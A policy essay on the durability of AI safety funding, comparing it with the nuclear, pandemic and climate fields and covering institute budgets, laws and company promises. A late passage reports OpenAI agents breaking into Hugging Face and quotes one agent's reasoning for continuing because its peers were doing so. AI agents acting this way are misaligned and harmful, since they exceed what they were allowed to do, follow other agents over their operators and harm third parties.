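The British government opened the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, without an act of Parliament, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) emphasized national security and protection from crime. The institute describes itself as a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models.

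The institute's budget was £66 million in 2025/26. DSIT's research plans (2025) allotted it £60 million a year for the following four years to maintain current operations. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16% less than £66 million did in 2025/26, so the plan amounted to a gradual cut in real terms. DSIT also warned that its figures were only a guide and that it might move money away from work that fell short of expectations.

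In September 2026, Britain's AI minister told Parliament about several cases over the summer in which AI agents had taken serious actions that their operators did not intend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had reported such incidents. The next month, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise its budget to £100 million a year. The timing resembles the American increase in threat-reduction spending after September 2001, although the money was also part of a wider package to promote British AI.

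A larger budget doesn't guarantee that the institute will have models to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute can't compel companies to share them. In September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Britain regained access after 17 days. American nuclear specialists had a similar problem in Russia, where their money was of little use once the country refused them entry.

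In October 2025, a government minister was asked about giving the institute binding powers and said that existing regulators should handle most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*. A year later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of a legal right to examine models as one of ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The committee, made up of members of Parliament, can only recommend changes.

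The American centre, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is far smaller. It also opened as an AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about 0.4% of the American nuclear nonproliferation account. At $250,000 per employee, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

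Congress did not guarantee even that sum. In a statement explaining its 2026 spending, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, it said NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research but "up to" $10 million on the centre.

The administration has requested an increase in the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal year 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, so the centre would compete with other scientists for money in a shrinking agency. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), and House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

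Leadership at the US centre for AI safety has been much less stable than its budget. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the successor resigned after a few months, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The centre stopped publishing its research, and its officials now report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff will soften its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

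Some of that money would pay for work outside AI safety. NIST (2026) lists the centre's priorities as helping American businesses adopt AI, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and protecting American systems. The 2027 request does include tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, but also a commitment to promote American "dominance" of the market.

In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

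The European AI Office has a stronger legal position because the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to supervise companies that provide general-purpose models. Removing that duty would take a new law, which the Commission would have to propose and the European Parliament and member governments would have to approve. The Commission could still reorganize the office by its own decision, which is how it established the office in January 2024, according to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026).

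Staffing is the office's weak point. It had about 140 employees in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The two units that enforce the rules had 71 people in August, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects about 40 more positions in 2027. Those jobs depend on budget negotiations, and in its advertisement, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the Commission reserves the right to "adjust, postpone or cease recruitment". Even with all 40, the two units would have about 111 people. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

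### The summits after Bletchley

The British institute opened around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration there that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Governments also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

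At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Each framework was to explain which risks the company would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluator METR, listed 12 companies with published policies by late 2025. Eight of the 20 had therefore apparently missed the deadline, for which the commitments included no penalty.

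France called the third meeting, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment. Vice President JD Vance said there that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later, companies' new promises were about testing in more languages and data on how people use AI. These subjects are useful but have little to do with the catastrophic harm that governments discussed at Bletchley.

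The institutions have lasted better than the promises. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that set up bodies similar to the British institute, and Bengio's group has continued to publish reports. Similarly, the promises made at the nuclear security summits weakened once leaders stopped meeting, but an amended treaty remained in force. The AI summits have not yet produced a treaty. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure an international convention on AI safety.

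In September 2026, President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether they were complying.

### Which laws create recurring work

Several laws now require AI companies to do some safety work regardless of what their leaders want or donors will fund.

| Law | In effect | Work it requires | Largest fine |
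|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Testing models, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | Publishing and reviewing a safety framework, reporting on new models and incidents | $1 million per violation |
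| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

The European law gives officials the most power. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, obtain access to models and order a company to reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). California and New York mainly require companies to disclose what they do. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it may comply with the California law, though its customers and critics can read the framework.

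Members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals by early December 2026, which Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to stop the release of a dangerous model. They would create different amounts of work:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
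- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so every new model would need a review.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft with one Republican supporter, would station government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

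None of these proposals has passed, so they should not yet be counted in forecasts as a source of money. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that Democrats will take the majority in January and that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, has asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards. An industry group may prefer one national standard to many state laws, so its support for legislation doesn't imply that it wants a strict version.

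Governments may also weaken existing laws by postponing legal duties before anyone has had to comply with them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. According to Lawfare, the delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### How a legal duty outlasts a donor

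A grant ends on a date the donor chooses, but a law requiring companies to test each new model applies again with every release. The company must employ testers or hire an outside firm, and it pays them from sales revenue as an ordinary business expense. If public concern fades, the company still needs the tests until legislators repeal the law or officials stop enforcing it.

The size of the penalty and the chance of being caught determine how much a company has reason to spend. Suppose a company has €20 billion in worldwide turnover and thinks that skipping its tests would bring a 5% chance of the maximum European fine each year. Its expected loss is

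0.05 × 0.03 × €20 billion = €30 million a year

The company would save money by spending up to €30 million on tests that removed this risk, even if nobody there cared about safety. The same 5% chance of California's $1 million fine for one violation would mean an expected loss of only $50,000. Deterrence under California's law therefore has to come more from reputation, repeated violations and evidence that could be used in a lawsuit.

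The expected loss also depends on the AI Office's staffing. If a shortage of inspectors lowered the chance of a fine from 5% to 1%, the expected loss would fall to €6 million without any change in the law. Public spending on a few dozen officials can therefore support much more private spending, which can disappear if those officials are cut.

Laws that require testing could also support an industry with an interest in preserving those laws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that British AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for customers and regulators, already supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government estimated that this figure could reach nearly £20 billion by 2030. That would require growth of roughly 80% a year for five years, and much of the work would be ordinary checks for accuracy, bias or privacy, so the forecast is a poor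 guide to AI safety funding. But even a much smaller industry would give some evaluators an income that does not depend on donors.

Contractors helped to sustain threat reduction in a similar way. But an evaluator who depends on the company it examines has a reason to be lenient, and a company that must buy a test may choose the cheapest one that satisfies the regulator. The Commons committee named the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims as another gap in British rules. Requiring companies to test current models also does not fund research into problems that nobody yet knows how to test for, so donors or governments would still have to pay for that research.

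### What AI companies spend

No reliable total exists for company spending on safety, but it can be roughly estimated from staff numbers. If the leading companies together employ 500 to 2,000 people who work mainly on safety, and each costs $500,000 to $1 million a year, the total is $250 million to $2 billion a year. The pay range comes from The Counterfactual, a blog that estimates what senior researchers at these companies earn. The staff range is an assumption meant to cover the plausible numbers.

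The estimate leaves out computing, which could cost as much as the staff or more. It also depends heavily on what counts as safety work, because much safety work also improves the product. An engineer who blocks fraudulent accounts may belong to a "safety" team but not work on severe harm from advanced AI. If half the staff in the estimate do work like this engineer's, the totals fall by half. Shares make up a large part of many employees' pay, so a rise in a company's share price can make its safety spending look larger even if nobody has done more research.

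The upper end of this range is slightly more than all the donors in Manifund's directory combined expect to give in 2026, while the lower end is about an eighth as much. For a forecaster who treats company spending as a substitute for donations, its size is therefore very uncertain, as is its purpose.

AI companies' contributions to outside work are easier to see than their internal spending, but they are still hard to measure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million, according to Manifund. Charities also contributed, and the amount each backer gave is not public. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered a new British laboratory, which will apply AI to biological threats, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits cost a company less than their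 face value if it has spare computing power, and the laboratory can't pay its staff with them.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

OpenAI made the best-known company promise of resources for AI safety. In July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models.

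The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's supply doubled every year, that fifth would be only 2.5% of the total by mid-2026. The announcement also set no amount for any year, so OpenAI could delay providing most of the computing power without clearly breaking the promise.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, less than a year into the four-year plan. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike's statement supports the claim that the team was short of computing power, though departing employees may remember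 such disputes selectively.

That summer, after a group of senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the commitment, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would give at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". The promise was no longer limited to computing power secured by 2023, so it could be much larger. Its purpose also widened from controlling superhuman systems to safety of any kind, so filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT could now count towards the total. OpenAI would have had to do much of that filtering anyway.

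The OpenAI episode shows how easily a company can redefine a voluntary commitment after the people who wanted it have left. It is not evidence that companies abandon safety research altogether, since OpenAI continued to do some after 2024. An enforceable commitment would have fixed the amount for each year, defined the eligible work and let an outside auditor see the records. MacArthur's grantees at least had contracts that specified how much money they would receive and when.

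### The safety work that customers pay for

A company that sells AI systems can't stop all safety work when public concern fades. A bank won't let an AI agent handle its accounts if the agent leaks data or ignores instructions, and a consumer product that helps people commit crimes invites lawsuits. The incidents Narayan described were commercial problems as well as warnings about more capable systems, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The commercial motive for safety work should grow stronger as companies sell agents that work for hours without supervision.

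AI companies have the least commercial reason to spend on safety when the harm would fall on people who aren't their customers. A business buying an AI service has little reason to pay extra for a lower chance that a stranger will use the same model to make a biological weapon. It may not notice the difference between a 1-in-1,000 risk and a 1-in-10,000 risk, because neither is likely to affect its own work. A catastrophe would also hurt the developer, but the developer can't lose more than the company is worth, and the harm to everyone else could be far greater.

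Customers also have little influence over models that a company uses only internally. The Commons committee identified weak controls on training and internal use as a gap, but customers are unlikely to press for stronger ones because they may not know these models exist. Other neglected work could delay a release or help competitors. If one company pays for a better test of dangerous abilities and publishes it, competitors can use it without sharing the cost. Joint funds and government institutes exist partly to solve this problem.

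Commercial safety spending may therefore keep rising while the work most important for preventing a catastrophe loses support.

### Experts who change employers

Specialists in AI safety move easily between companies, charities and governments. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before becoming the British institute's chief technology officer. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and also security adviser to a government AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American institute, moved the other way and joined Anthropic in 2025.

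The EU's AI Office hired its first safety specialists from Oxford, the think tank RAND, Google and the British institute. It took on 27 technology specialists in two rounds of recruitment in 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, but in 2025 it was still looking for a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain has recruited well despite paying less than companies do, and they call technical staff the British institute's most important asset.

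Nobody has published a full count of these moves, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Some of those who left continued the same work elsewhere. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within weeks.

This mobility makes AI expertise less likely to be lost than the nuclear inspectors' skills, which few employers outside government could use. If donors left, many researchers could find jobs at AI companies within months and stay familiar with the newest models. But they might not continue the same research or be free to criticize their employer. The Counterfactual reports that AI companies have paid researchers up to five times their university salaries. With a pay gap that large, a charity or public institute that loses its funding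 for even one year may be unable to hire the same people back.

### Public opinion and political opposition

In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% felt more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that year, 80% wanted the government to have rules for AI safety and data security, even if the rules slowed AI development.

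AI has had much less influence on what people demand from politicians. The Counterfactual cites the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026, in which AI ranked near the bottom of 30 issues, scoring 24% compared with 84% for the cost of living and 75% for healthcare. Nuclear polls showed a similar gap between worrying about a danger and treating it as a priority. The Yale poll came before the summer's incidents with AI agents, and by November the Associated Press described growing public anxiety, so AI may have since become more important to voters.

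Organized interests have more room to influence policy when an issue is a low priority. The Counterfactual puts the AI industry's federal lobbying at $105 million in 2025, against $310,000 for the Center for AI Safety's political arm. This exaggerates the imbalance because it compares a whole industry with one group, and companies also lobby about chip exports, taxes and power supplies. The gap in campaign money is smaller but still large. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had $125 million, while Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports AI safeguards. Meta was spending another $65 million to elect state officials friendly to the industry.

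Much of this opposition is to binding rules, and those who oppose them may still support a public testing centre. OpenAI has asked for more money for the American centre, and the administration, which prefers self-policing, has requested a budget increase of about 150% for it. Companies can benefit from a government body that sets common standards and reassures customers, as long as it cannot delay their products. The more immediate political danger for public AI safety funding may therefore be that the centre's budget grows while it publishes little and spends more of its time promoting American AI.

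## Which conditions behind the nuclear decline hold for AI

Seven conditions helped nuclear risk funding either last or disappear. As of late 2026, two of them hold for AI safety funding, three partly hold and two do not.

| Condition | Effect on nuclear money | For AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty that calms the public | Gave campaigners a reason to stop in 1963 | Does not hold | Governments have signed no AI safety treaty |
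| A countable task that can be finished | Sustained budgets, then justified cuts | Does not hold | Each new model needs new tests |
| A partner who can leave | Ended most work in Russia | Partly holds | Britain's testers need companies' consent, but the EU's have legal powers |
| Permanent agencies | Sustained government money | Partly holds | Three public offices exist, but only the European one enforces a law |
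| Dependence on one donor | Made MacArthur's exit more damaging | Holds | One couple supplies about half of donor money |
| Donors' wealth tied to one industry | Helped to halve the budget of Turner's initiative | Holds | Much of the money depends on shares in technology companies |
| Loss of specialists | Made cuts harder to reverse | Partly holds | Researchers can move to companies, but very few people can evaluate grants |

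Both conditions that hold for AI concern private donors, so private funding for AI safety is more exposed than government funding to the causes of the nuclear decline. MacArthur stopped funding nuclear work after a new president reviewed programmes that earlier trustees had chosen. Moskovitz and Tuna, by contrast, chose their causes themselves, and no successor is likely to take over their giving soon. But they could change their minds without having to persuade a board of outsiders.

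Share prices are also tied to the danger in AI in a way they were not in the nuclear field. Ted Turner's media shares had no connection with nuclear danger, but several AI safety donors own shares in companies that build AI. A crash would reduce their giving but would also leave those companies with less money to train larger models, so the danger might grow more slowly as donations fell. A boom would increase both donations and the danger. This makes donations more volatile, but it may keep them more in proportion to the danger. The match would be loose, because people would keep using existing models after a crash, and a company short of cash might dismiss safety researchers before product engineers.

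Political attention to AI risk has already fallen once without a treaty. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that worry peaked in 2023–2024 and that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions. He partly blames sensational campaigners who demanded extreme measures without enough evidence, an explanation he has an interest in as the head of an AI company. Whatever the cause, donors greatly increased their giving in 2025 and expected to triple it in 2026, when by Amodei's account politicians were more interested in growth. A calmer public would therefore not necessarily reduce donor money, at least not immediately.

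AI safety has no countable task, so nobody can cut its funding on the grounds that the last model is now safe, as Congress could cut nuclear risk funding when Russia's plutonium reactors closed. But this also makes progress harder to show. Richard Lugar could show Congress a list of destroyed missiles. Britain's institute can count the models it has tested, but that count is weak evidence of how much danger remains.

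Government support is weakest in the United States. IFP, a think tank, wants Congress to give the American AI testing centre at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. A larger budget alone would not make the centre permanent, and $84 million, though three times the administration's latest request, is less than 4% of the American nuclear nonproliferation account.

### Whether nuclear funding is a fair comparison

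Rockefeller, W. Alton Jones, John Merck, Ford, Scherman, Public Welfare, Hewlett and MacArthur all stopped funding the nuclear field between the mid-1990s and 2022. These eight exits shared several causes, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent exits would be. All eight foundations decided to leave after the Cold War ended. Jones and Merck left at about the same time, and Ford, Scherman and Public Welfare ended their programmes around the financial crisis. MacArthur's exit did more damage because other funders had already left.

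Statisticians have a simple correction for cases that resemble each other. If *n* cases have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this number of independent cases:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Nobody has measured the correlation between these foundations' decisions. If it was 0.5, the eight exits count as 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent cases. If it was 0.2, they count as about 3.3. A forecaster who treats them as eight independent warnings will be much too confident.

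People also notice causes that faded more than causes that kept their funding. Suppose 20 causes each depended on a few foundations, and 5 lost their funding. If people are four times as likely to mention a cause that faded as one that didn't, faded causes will make up 57% of their examples, although only 25% of the causes faded. The bias can also run the other way, because people may have forgotten a cause that lost its funding long ago and left no organization behind. To build a fairer reference class, researchers could list every cause that foundations supported in some past year, such as 1984, and track the funding of each.

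Writers on AI have also studied nuclear history for reasons unrelated to funding. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. It groups them under early efforts to control a new technology, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of these groups is about how long funding lasts, so the popularity of the comparison is no evidence that it suits this question.

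Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI has many uses, is digital and hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably, often outside government. Hatz replies that comparing different cases can still be useful because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This argument supports using nuclear history to look for reasons funding fades, but not to estimate how often it does.

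Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons should change a funding forecast. AI changes from month to month and more than a billion people use it, whereas nuclear weapons became almost invisible to the public once tests moved underground. A fifteen-year quiet period like the one after 1963 therefore seems unlikely. But people who use a chatbot every day without trouble may come to worry less about AI.

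Private companies build AI, and they would continue the safety work their customers want even if donors and governments stopped funding AI safety. Nuclear weapons had no customers who could demand such work.

AI incidents also recur. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so public fear depended on tests and diplomatic crises. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which gave people a real event to react to. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites METR's finding that the agents recognized the attack as unintended but took part anyway. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

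A series of such incidents could renew interest in AI safety each time it began to fall. Britain announced extra money for its institute in October, after a summer of incidents, which fits this pattern. But people may grow used to incidents that hurt nobody, and companies can fix each visible fault without addressing its cause.

### A danger that lasts or a danger that passes

Whether a fall in funding would be a mistake depends partly on whether the risk is a state risk or a transition risk. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and lasts as long as the condition does, while a transition risk, also called a step risk, comes from moving into a new condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

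The Earth's exposure to asteroids is a state risk, and the total danger grows with time. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*

A 1% annual risk accumulates to about 10% after ten years, 39% after fifty and 63% after a century. The total risk from a transition, by contrast, does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. Most of that risk falls during the transition, and very little remains afterwards.

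Nuclear weapons pose a state risk, which lasts as long as governments keep them. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) calls long-term reliance on the weapons "a recipe for catastrophe", but notes that people value them because they seem to make major war less frequent. This trade-off still has to be managed every year, so the end of the Cold War didn't remove the reason for nuclear risk funding.

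The EA Forum article suggests that AI may be the clearest example of a transition risk, with most of the danger coming when people first build systems far more capable than themselves. If people manage to control those systems, they could use them to help keep later ones safe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing such systems to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He uses the comparison to ask how much danger is worth accepting. Because a patient who recovers no longer needs surgery, the comparison also implies that funders could stop paying for safety work after a successful transition.

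A later fall in AI safety funding could therefore be justified. If funding stayed down, that would still count as a fade, but not as a failure. The transition view also makes timing more important. If most of the danger comes within the next several years, a shortage of money could do great harm in 2028 but might not matter in 2045.

This argument depends on someone being able to tell when the transition is over. Many researchers would consider it over once they solve "alignment", the problem of making AI systems act as people intend or in accordance with human values. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* tries to define a solution, and one of its conditions is that people can obtain a significant part of the benefits of superintelligence from the AI agents in question. The paper calls the usual standard "quite hazy", which makes that standard a poor basis for deciding when to close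 a programme.

Alignment may also never be finished. *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026) objects to treating alignment as a single scientific project that either succeeds or fails. The paper argues that four assumptions often made by people who speak of "solving" alignment may each be false: that it is all or nothing, mainly technical, realistically achievable and easy to define in practice.

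Großmann makes a similar objection in three steps. First, people disagree about what AI systems should do, and their views change, partly because they use AI. A system that suited its users in 2026 might not suit them in 2036. Second, even if the requirements were fixed, testers could not fully verify that a general system meets them. Großmann cites proofs that no procedure can decide, for every sufficiently powerful program, whether it will behave as required on all possible inputs, and that a finite set of tests generally can't establish this either. Third, systems that each behave well may still cause harm together, for example by competing with one another.

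Rare failures matter more as use grows. A system that fails badly once in a million tasks would do so 1,000 times a day if people gave it a billion tasks a day. The danger lasts as long as people use the system, so it is a state risk even if the original transition went well.

The mathematical results apply to the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges, and narrow systems may be much easier to check. The results are a reason to doubt that any certificate will let everyone stop testing. Airlines, for example, still pay for maintenance on aircraft whose designs regulators approved decades ago. But the results don't imply that spending must stay at its peak, because inspecting a mature technology can cost less than learning to make it safe.

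AI probably brings a period of unusual danger followed by a need for permanent supervision. If so, funding should rise steeply and later fall to a lower level without ending. Donors are well suited to funding the temporary research, but laws and company revenue would be a safer source of money for the permanent supervision. The main danger is that people cut the money too early. If a leading company announced that it had solved alignment, this could reassure the public much as the 1963 test ban did. The achievement could be real and still leave most of the danger in place.

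### Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

Pandemic and climate funding offer a check on the nuclear record because they had mostly different donors and causes. But both fields are already well known, so including them doesn't remove the bias towards memorable cases.

*Trends in funding for coronavirus vaccine research and development* (Fleming, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports more than $6.7 billion in grants from governments and charities for 2020–2025. Grants that began in 2020 made up 51% of the total. The yearly amount had fallen 85% from its peak by 2023 and 99% by 2025.

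The fall was smaller in broader measures. *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030* (Apeagyei, Bisignano and colleagues, 2025) covers all health aid to low- and middle-income countries, most of which is unrelated to pandemics. The OECD's *Spending on crisis preparedness and critical care capacities* covers what its mostly rich member countries spent on preparing for and responding to crises. It reports average growth of 6% a year from 2019 to 2023, or about 26% in total.

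| Funding | Before | Peak | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus vaccine grants | Close to the 2025 level | $3.4 billion (2020) | $35 million (2025) |
| Of these, for vaccines against many strains or coronaviruses | – | $199 million (2022) | $26 million (2025) |
| Mpox vaccine grants | – | $169 million (2023) | $32 million (2025) |
| All health aid, in 2023 dollars | Roughly level, 2011–2019 | $80.3 billion (2021) | $38.4 billion (2025 estimate) |
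| OECD countries' preparedness and response | 2019 baseline | Nearly $140 a person (2021) | About 26% above 2019 (2023) |

The vaccine figures somewhat exaggerate the collapse, because Fleming and colleagues count each grant in full in its first year, although researchers may spend it over several, and they leave out private companies. Their data also start in 2020, so they relied on other knowledge when they stated that funding has returned nearly to its earlier level. Some of the decline was reasonable, since existing vaccines still prevent most severe illness and manufacturers can now update them quickly. But grants for broader vaccines, which might help against the next coronavirus, fell 87% in three years.

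Even at the height of the COVID-19 emergency, little aid was for preventing the next pandemic. In 2020 low-income countries received about $4 a person in aid to respond to COVID-19 and 4 cents a person for pandemic preparedness, according to *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*. Think Global Health's *Avoiding health spending panic and neglect* puts all preparedness aid over thirty years at $6.5 billion, or a little over $200 million a year.

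The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against future epidemics, asked donors for $3.5 billion while COVID-19 was still spreading. By March 2022 it had raised just over $1.5 billion (Ravelo, 2022, *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*). It is now asking for $2.5 billion for the five years from 2027. The Pandemic Fund, which helps countries prepare for pandemics, also fell short, with pledges of $982 million toward a $2 billion target (Devex, *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*).

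New rules have lasted better than the money, though not all are in force. Amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect in September 2025, according to PreventionWeb. World Health Organization (WHO) members had adopted a Pandemic Agreement that May, but countries could not sign it until they agreed on an annex about sharing disease samples and the benefits from them. Scientific American described those months of talks as a struggle.

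Some permanent institutions protected funding better than others. The American government dismantled USAID, its main foreign aid agency, in 2025 and announced in 2026 that it was leaving the WHO after almost 78 years, as PBS reports. Apeagyei and colleagues estimate that American health aid fell 67% in 2025, while health aid from the World Bank hardly changed. Much of the World Bank's money comes from loan repayments and long-standing commitments, so a single new government could not withdraw it. For AI safety, this suggests that the source of an institute's income matters more than its age or legal status.

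Covid also combines the two kinds of risk, since the emergency passed but another pandemic could start in any year. GPMB, an expert group that monitors pandemic preparedness, warned in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) that the risk was growing faster than investment. The group exists to press for more preparation, so its judgement is not neutral, but the risk has clearly not fallen by 99%.

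This class suggests that funding is more likely to fall steeply where an incident caused it to rise, possibly within about three years. It applies best to government money, such as Britain's response to the incidents of 2026, and less well to the main AI donors, most of whom were giving before the public became interested. The record suggests that money raised after an AI incident will mostly pay for repairing the damage and preventing similar accidents, and much less for research on more capable systems. Repeated incidents could keep total funding high, but each might redirect the money.

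### Climate philanthropy

Donations for limiting climate change have followed almost the opposite course. The table covers money for mitigation, which means reducing greenhouse gases.

| Year | Foundations | Foundations and individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Under $3 billion | – |
| 2022 | – | $7.8–12.8 billion |
| 2023 | About $4.6 billion | About $9.4–15.4 billion |
| 2024 | $6 billion | $11.7–18.4 billion |
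| 2025, early signs | Steady or higher | Steady or higher |

The foundation figures come from Menon and Dooley's *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (2026); the amounts for 2020 and 2023 are calculated from the growth rates they report. The 2022 range comes from Beasley's *Climate philanthropy report shows disappointing lack of funding* (2023). The 2023 range is calculated from the 20% growth reported in ClimateWorks' *Climate Giving Surges 20% in 2023, Outpaces Growth in Global Philanthropy* (2024), and the 2024 range comes from ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026).

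American prices rose about 21% between 2020 and 2024, so foundation giving grew by at least 65% after inflation. The ranges are wide because little is known about individual donors. All these estimates come from ClimateWorks, which makes climate grants itself and has received money from Coefficient Giving.

Total climate giving was flat from 2021 to 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate Giving Flatlined in 2022, but Foundation Giving Rose Slightly* (2023). Individuals gave less, possibly because share prices fell widely that year, while foundations gave 12% more. AI safety donors also had less to give in 2022, but funding for both fields later reached new highs. A single bad year in the markets is therefore weak evidence that funding will fade.

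Climate funding is also evidence against the idea that treaties end a field's support. Nearly every government joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, and foundations later doubled their climate grants. The agreement asks governments to submit new plans every five years, which reminds people that the work is unfinished. The 1963 test ban had no such schedule. An AI treaty with regular reviews might likewise maintain interest.

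Climate work has other advantages that AI safety lacks. ClimateWorks included more than 90 foundations in its 2023 count, so losing any one of them could not hurt the field as much as MacArthur's departure hurt nuclear work. Many businesses and workers also benefit from climate goals. Menon and Dooley put global investment in clean energy at $2.2 trillion in 2025 and the number of clean energy jobs at about 35 million in 2023. Companies that test AI systems could one day provide similar support for AI safety, but their industry is still small.

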